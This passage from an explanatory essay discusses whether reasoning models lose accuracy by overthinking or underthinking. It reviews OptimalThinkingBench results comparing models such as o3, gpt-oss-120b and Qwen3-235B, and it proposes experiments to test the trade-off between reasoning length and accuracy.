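So the evidence that losses will last longer on judgement tasks is weak. Developers can also use another model to grade and reward open-ended answers, which would reduce the difference between these tasks and mathematics or code. A fair test would be to train two copies of an open-weight model, one on mathematics and code alone and the other also on forecasting questions with known outcomes. If only the second copy stopped losing accuracy on new forecasting questions at large reasoning budgets, the lack of feedback in training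 would be a likely cause of the losses.

### Less overthinking, more underthinking

Even if developers can train models to stop sooner, those models may do worse on hard problems. *OptimalThinkingBench* tests models on simple questions, where it penalizes length, and on hard problems. Aggarwal and colleagues tested 33 models and combined the two results into an F1 score, which is close to the lower result when the two differ greatly. Switching reasoning on raised Claude Sonnet 4's combined score from 48.3 to 64.2, because the gain on hard problems outweighed the length penalty on simple questions.

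No model did well on both. OpenAI's o3 had the highest combined score, 71.1, followed by the company's open-weight gpt-oss-120b with 68.3. Apart from the gpt-oss models, every open-weight model scored below 50.

The researchers also tried several remedies, including rewards that favour shorter traces, a router that decides when to use reasoning, and prompts that discourage overthinking. Many of these raised scores on one set and lowered them on the other. A model that learns to be brief on easy questions may also stop too early on hard ones, as GPT-5.2 seems to have done on family-relationship puzzles.

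This is better evidence about wasted tokens than about lost accuracy, because the score on the simple set penalises length even when the answer is right. A developer could accept the wasted tokens and train the model only to avoid the errors that longer reasoning causes, which might hurt performance on hard problems much less.

The trade-off isn't fixed either. On simple questions, gpt-oss-120b used 154 reasoning tokens on average, while Qwen3-235B used 1,632 for nearly the same accuracy (97.1% against 98.3%). On hard problems, gpt-oss-120b was slightly more accurate than Qwen3-235B (57.9% against 55.5%) and used less than half as many tokens. One model can therefore be better than another at both stopping early and solving hard problems. These results date from 2025. The researchers can generate new questions of the same kind, so repeating the test on current models would be practical. If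 the newest models scored above 90 on both sets, the trade-off would look like a limitation of the 2025 models. If each effort setting still did well on only one set, users would have to keep deciding how much reasoning a question needs.
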